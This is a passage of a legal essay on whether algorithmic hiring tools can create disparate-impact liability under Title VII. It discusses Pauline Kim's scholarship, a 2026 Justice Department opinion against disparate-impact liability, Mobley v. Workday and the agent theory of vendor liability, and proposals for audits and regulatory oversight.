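Kim developed this reply in "Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination", her response to an article by Joshua Kroll, Barocas and five others. They had suggested that *Ricci* might prevent an employer from correcting an algorithm after the fact. Kim answered that an audit only shows the employer what its model does, and that changing the model for future applicants takes nothing away from people who have already been through the process.

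Her "Race-Aware Algorithms" responds to scholars who defended race-conscious corrections as a form of affirmative action. Kim thinks they concede too much, because affirmative-action law requires a special justification for treating people differently by race, and many corrections don't treat anyone differently. Developers can replace a biased target variable, collect more representative data or audit the results without giving any applicant a different score because of race. Reserving places for a group, or using a different cutoff for each group, is much harder to defend. Congress banned race-based cutoffs and score adjustments on employment tests in 1991. Kim's third recommendation to the EEOC was to make clear that employers may correct a biased tool.

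Black and colleagues designed their proposal with this problem in mind. Some methods reduce disparity by training the software on data about race, and scholars disagree about when this is lawful. A developer who searches for less discriminatory algorithms needs such data only to compare finished models, and Black and colleagues say this comparison should not raise concerns about disparate treatment.

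That may be too strong, since the employer still chooses the second model because of its effect on racial groups. Timing probably matters more. If the employer compares the models on old records before anyone applies, no applicant can claim to have lost a place. If it runs the first model on 1,000 real applicants and then switches, 40 people in group A can show that they would have advanced, and the case looks much more like *Ricci*. It is safer for the employer to look for alternatives before anyone applies and to apply any later correction only to new applicants.

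### The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion

The federal government has since turned against disparate-impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told the EEOC and other agencies to give such cases lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). EEOC Chair Andrea Lucas later asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether the agency's reading of disparate impact was constitutional. The office's opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued on June 9, concluded that it was not.

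The Office objects that the EEOC's guidelines allow liability for unequal results regardless of the employer's intent. Nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so employers have a reason to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. The Office thinks the Constitution forbids the government from creating that pressure, and its main example is *Ricci*. It reads section 703(k) as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, much as the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), and does not declare the section void.

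On this reading, the employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The plaintiff must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and that an available alternative would have less impact and be equally effective, taking cost into account. The plaintiff loses if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

A court that followed the opinion would have to reject the duty to search, although the opinion never mentions algorithms. An employer would not need to show that it had looked for anything better, and the retailer's commuting model would easily qualify as helpful. In principle, a plaintiff could still win by pointing to an LDA, because an LDA performs as well as the model in use. The Office even says that refusing an alternative with no downside suggests a discriminatory motive. But the plaintiff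 would have to find the LDA and prove that it had no downside.

The Office also says that race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. That could cover an employer that chose the second model because its ratio was 0.90. This is hard to reconcile with the rule on alternatives, under which refusing the second model could be evidence of discrimination against group B. The Office supported its statement about race-neutral actions by citing *Callais* and Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a case against a school board, but neither was a ruling on Title VII.

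Other parts of the opinion conflict with existing law. The Office presumes that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are job-related, although the Supreme Court rejected requirements like these in *Griggs*. It takes the phrase "equally effective" from *Wards Cove* and an earlier opinion that only four justices joined, but Congress undid that part of *Wards Cove* in 1991. A practice that is merely convenient would probably have failed even the lenient business justification test in *Wards Cove*.

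The Supreme Court might agree with the Office. In a 2015 housing case, the Court warned that basing liability only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions, and *Callais* shows that it is willing to narrow a civil rights statute for similar reasons. Until the Court narrows Title VII, *Griggs* and section 703(k) bind the lower courts. The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII and state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers.

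It has considerably affected federal agencies. On June 29, the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which had encouraged employers to act when they found that a practice had an adverse impact. Employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026). An employer that corrected a biased model might have wanted that defense. In October, the agency also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

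The Office also found the Uniform Guidelines unlawful, partly because their validation requirements are so detailed. It counted 34 "essential" requirements for documenting a criterion-related study alone. OPM, the federal personnel agency, has removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations to conform to the opinion. HR Daily Advisor reported that the Labor Department eliminated its own regulations containing the Guidelines, effective October 26, when it withdrew a set of rules for federal contractors.

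The EEOC is still withdrawing its version. Its regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the rescission to the White House for review, but it does not appear to have published a final rule by early December. If the EEOC completes the withdrawal, Black and colleagues would lose their clearest authority for a reasonable search. They could still rely on the word "necessity" in the statute and the decisions that follow *Lorillard*, which the EEOC cannot repeal.

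## Who is liable, and what lawsuits cannot do

The duties discussed so far fall on the employer, which often did not build the model. A vendor may have chosen the target variable, collected the training data and sold the same software to thousands of companies. Title VII regulates employers, employment agencies and labor unions, and does not mention software companies.

### Kim on employers, vendors and platforms

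In 2017, Kim put the responsibility for a model's effects on the employer that uses it. She left open whether Title VII's provision on employment agencies reached vendors, calling it "highly uncertain." Either way, she expected employers who faced liability to press their vendors to avoid biased results.

This is a reasonable expectation of a large employer that can refuse to buy until it sees test results. A small business buying a standard product has much less influence. It may also have too few applicants to notice a disparity that would be obvious across all the vendor's customers.

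Kim then examined online platforms that advertise jobs and match people with them, first with Sharion Scott in "Discrimination in Online Employment Recruiting" (2018) and then in "Manipulating Opportunity" (2020). These platforms can affect who gets a job before anyone applies. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found in a field study that an internet advertisement for science and engineering jobs was less likely to reach women than men. Kim said in her 2023 testimony that platforms can distribute advertisements unevenly even when the employer has asked for neutral targeting. Women who never see an advertisement don't apply, so they aren't counted in selection rates.

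A platform's liability may depend on whether it is an "employment agency", which Title VII defines as a person who regularly undertakes "to procure employees for an employer" or to procure job opportunities for workers. Kim told the EEOC that very few courts had applied this definition, and that it was unclear when a platform would meet it or what duties employers had when they recruited through one. Her fourth recommendation was that the EEOC offer guidance on platforms' responsibilities. Where the EEOC could not hold a platform liable, it could still study the platform's algorithms and warn employers about them. Kim did not propose her own test for when a platform or vendor is covered.

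### *Mobley v. Workday*

A federal court in California has since had to decide whether Title VII can apply to a vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. One feature estimates how well an applicant's skills match the job. Every company rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

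Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency, but she allowed him to try again. According to Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he then added two theories, that Workday was an "indirect employer", roughly a company that controls people's access to jobs with other companies, and that it was an agent of the employers. Title VII's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of one, so an agent can itself be liable.

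According to Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, Judge Lin asked the parties before ruling whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a service that screened out everyone who attended a historically black college. Employers who didn't know about the filter would have no discriminatory intent, so if the law did not cover vendors, nobody would be liable for disparate treatment. The gap is smaller for disparate impact, which does not depend on intent.

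Judge Lin ruled on the new complaint on July 12, 2024. She rejected the employment-agency theory because Mobley had not shown that Workday recruited candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But she let the agent theory go forward because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting applicants or advancing them to an interview.

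Workday argued that it only supplied a tool for applying each employer's criteria. Judge Lin answered that, on the facts alleged, the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. By contrast, she said, the maker of a spreadsheet program would not be an employer's agent if the employer used the program to sort workers by birthdate and remove those over forty. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims proceed. Because she accepted the agent theory, she did not decide whether Workday was an indirect employer.

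The court ruled only on the complaint, so Mobley still has to prove that employers gave Workday this role and that its tools had a disparate impact. Under this ruling, a case about the platforms Kim studied could still come out differently, because a website that finds candidates and sends them to employers comes much closer to procuring employees than software that screens people who have already applied. Workday now also sells a tool called Fetch, which suggests people for open jobs.

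The best-known ruling in the case concerns a different statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. In May 2025, Judge Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective, which allows applicants aged forty or older to join Mobley's age claim. Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so Chang thinks this may be the largest collective a court has ever certified. Mobley's race claim under Title VII is not part of it. His separate request to represent a class was still pending in February 2026, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

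The main rulings of 2026 also left the Title VII question unresolved. In March, Judge Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination statute, as HR Dive reported. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately. According to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026), she reasoned that an appeal would not bring the case closer to an end while the parties were still exchanging evidence.

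Between those rulings, on June 22, Judge Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, because Workday allegedly runs its screening from its headquarters in the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law Workday is responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Judge Lin also struck a new theory that Workday was directly liable as an employer because it used the same tools to choose its own staff. The plaintiffs had added this theory without permission, so she did not decide whether it was sound.

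The Title VII claims against Workday therefore still depend on the agent theory. In September, Chang expected the case to reach summary judgment, where a judge can decide claims without a trial, "within the next few years".

### Whether the agent theory needs the EEOC

The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024 with a brief that cited its guidance on algorithms. The agency later deleted the guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court had meanwhile ended the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Workday has cited that decision against the age claim. Chang concludes that a similar argument could not defeat the agent theory.

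Chang starts with the word "agent", which Title VII does not define. In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court held that when Congress uses a common-law term without defining it, the term normally keeps its common-law meaning. Chang takes the common-law meaning of agency from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law. One party (the principal) must agree that another will act on its behalf and subject to its control, and the other must accept. Neither Mobley's complaint nor Judge Lin's orders relied on deference to the EEOC, so the EEOC's change of policy does not remove the theory's legal basis.

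This argument is persuasive about the EEOC. Control is the harder problem, because an employer usually cannot inspect a vendor's model or supervise the model as it works. Chang replies that a principal needs only the right to control its agent, even if the principal rarely uses it. Employers can cancel the contract, turn off features, audit the results and override a rejection.

Those powers seem too common to establish agency. A company can also cancel its telephone service, but that does not make the telephone company its agent. Chang's argument is stronger when it considers how much of the decision the employer has handed over. On this view, a vendor is an agent if its software rejects people before a recruiter sees their applications, but not if it supplies a searchable database of candidates. If the software only makes recommendations, Chang would ask whether recruiters almost always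 follow them. This test is sensible and fits Judge Lin's reasoning, but a plaintiff would need evidence from the employers about what their recruiters do.

An appeals court might also read "any agent" more narrowly. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Lin, held that these words do not make individual supervisors personally liable. Judge Lin distinguished the case because it was about protecting people with limited resources, and Workday is not in that position. Chang calls Workday's reliance on *Miller* "a regional outlier", but most other federal appeals courts agree with *Miller* about supervisors. They have less often considered companies that take over part of an employer's hiring.

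California regulations from October 2025 make the question easier under state law by defining an agent to include anyone who exercises a function traditionally exercised by the employer, including through an automated system. Under Title VII, the agent theory determines only whom an applicant can sue. If courts accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's view of disparate impact, disparate impact claims would become harder to win against both vendors and employers.

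### Why lawsuits fall short

Kim doubted in 2017 that lawsuits would do enough, even with favorable rules, because applicants would find it very hard to detect that a biased model had rejected them. Mobley could suspect a pattern because he had applied for so many jobs and received some rejections within minutes. Someone who applies for five jobs and hears nothing has little reason to suspect an algorithm. Kim added in 2023 that discrimination has always been harder to detect in hiring than in firing, because the evidence is inside a company the applicant never joined.

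An applicant who suspects a model needs experts to test it, and the experts need data. A magistrate judge's order of May 29, 2026, in the Workday case shows how hard it can be to get that data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that the plaintiffs asked for Workday's tests of its own tools for bias. The judge refused because attorney-client privilege protected the tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for them and used the results to give legal advice.

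The plaintiffs also asked for the records of people who had applied to Workday's customers. The judge refused this too, because the customers own those records under their contracts with Workday, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). Some outside parties that received subpoenas for the data had already told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. The plaintiffs did get Workday's reports to the government about its own workforce.

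The order weakens one of the main practical arguments for suing a vendor. A single case against Workday could in principle address a tool that thousands of employers use, which would be far more efficient than suing each employer. But if each customer controls its own applicants' records, the plaintiffs may still have to approach the employers separately.

Money is another obstacle to suing. Kim thought the natural remedy for a biased model was an order to revise it or stop using it, so applicants would have little prospect of large damages, and most could not afford the experts they would need. Their prospects are worse than she suggests, because Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. A plaintiff who wins a disparate-impact case can recover lost wages, but may have trouble showing that a fair model would have gotten them the job when hundreds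 of others also applied.

The EEOC can bring cases that individuals can't afford. But when Kim wrote in 2017, it was receiving nearly 100,000 complaints a year and had a persistent backlog. It would also have needed more technical expertise to investigate models. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that even before the executive order of April 2025, the agency had never brought its own suit over an employer's use of AI. Now that the agency is retreating from disparate impact altogether, more money and expertise would probably make little difference.

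### Making employers pay for not testing

Congress could encourage lawsuits by making them easier to win or by increasing damages. Kim worried that if Congress went too far, employers would avoid testing their tools or stop using them, even those that could help correct existing bias. She had the same worry about making employers liable for every step of a selection process.

In "The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention" (2020), Ifeoma Ajunwa, a legal scholar who studies automated hiring, proposes that an employer's failure to audit its hiring platform and correct any disparate impact should count as prima facie evidence of discriminatory intent. The employer would then have to rebut that evidence or risk losing. Because the claim would allege intentional discrimination, an applicant who won could also seek compensatory and punitive damages.

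This would deal with Kim's first worry, since an employer could no longer protect itself by staying ignorant. It might make the second worse, because an employer could avoid the duty by going back to recruiters' unaided judgment, which may be just as biased and is harder to examine. Some employers would also lose their privilege in practice, because they would have to disclose their test results to prove they had audited the tool.

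The proposal also fits poorly with the usual meaning of intent. A small company may never have audited its software because it trusted the vendor or could not afford an audit. That may be careless, but it is weak evidence that the company wanted to exclude anyone. A duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms fits the law better, because an employer that ignored it would lose its job-relatedness defense without anyone having to call the failure intentional. The employer would also face lower damages than under the proposal, which should make employers less likely to abandon useful tools.

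### Data rights and regulatory oversight

Kim concluded in 2017 that policymakers might have to look beyond liability. She suggested that a regulator could approve models before use, as regulators do with drugs, or set standards for data and validity, with models that met the standards presumed legal. By 2023 she was more cautious about this kind of legal protection. She told the EEOC that many firms had responded to the threat of sexual harassment suits with procedures and checklists that signaled good faith but did not address the causes of harassment. She also warned that current best practices might later prove harmful.

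Kim's most recent work on the alternatives is a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Algorithmic Governance and the Law*. *Algorithmic Governance and Nondiscrimination Rights in the Workplace* (Kim 2025) compares discrimination law with individual rights over data and with regulatory oversight of algorithms. The individual rights include notice that an employer is using an algorithm, access to one's data, an explanation of the decision, and the chance to correct errors or contest the result. Kim thinks these rights are of limited use because algorithmic discrimination is systemic.

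Suppose, for example, that the retailer whose model favors short commutes rejects a Black applicant who lives across the city. Rights to notice and access would let her learn that a model had scored her, see the distance it used, and have an outdated address corrected. But if the address is right, there is nothing to correct. She also could not prove a disparity, because her own file would not show how the model treated other applicants.

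Some applicants are already trying such a route. In January 2026, plaintiffs sued Eightfold, another vendor of hiring software, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law, which regulate companies that compile reports on people. Chang notes that Eightfold only recommends candidates to recruiters, which would make it harder to portray as an employer's agent. The plaintiffs do not have to show that the software affects racial groups differently, so winning would not establish that it discriminates.

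Kim finds regulatory oversight more promising. A regulator could require the retailer to audit its model even if no applicant had complained. The audit would compare results across groups and might lead the retailer to drop commuting distance from the model. That would help later applicants, but the rejected applicant would get neither the job nor compensation. The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination*, which summarizes a recent article by Kim, reports that she therefore wants oversight to work alongside discrimination law.

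Oversight could also make lawsuits easier to bring. The magistrate judge protected Workday's bias tests partly because the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. If vendors had to file their audits with an agency, they would find it harder to claim privilege over them, and applicants might obtain the evidence they now lack. But if the law required only selection-rate ratios, the audits would have the faults that Raghavan and Kim found in the four-fifths rule, and if the agency kept the audits confidential, applicants would know no more than they do now.
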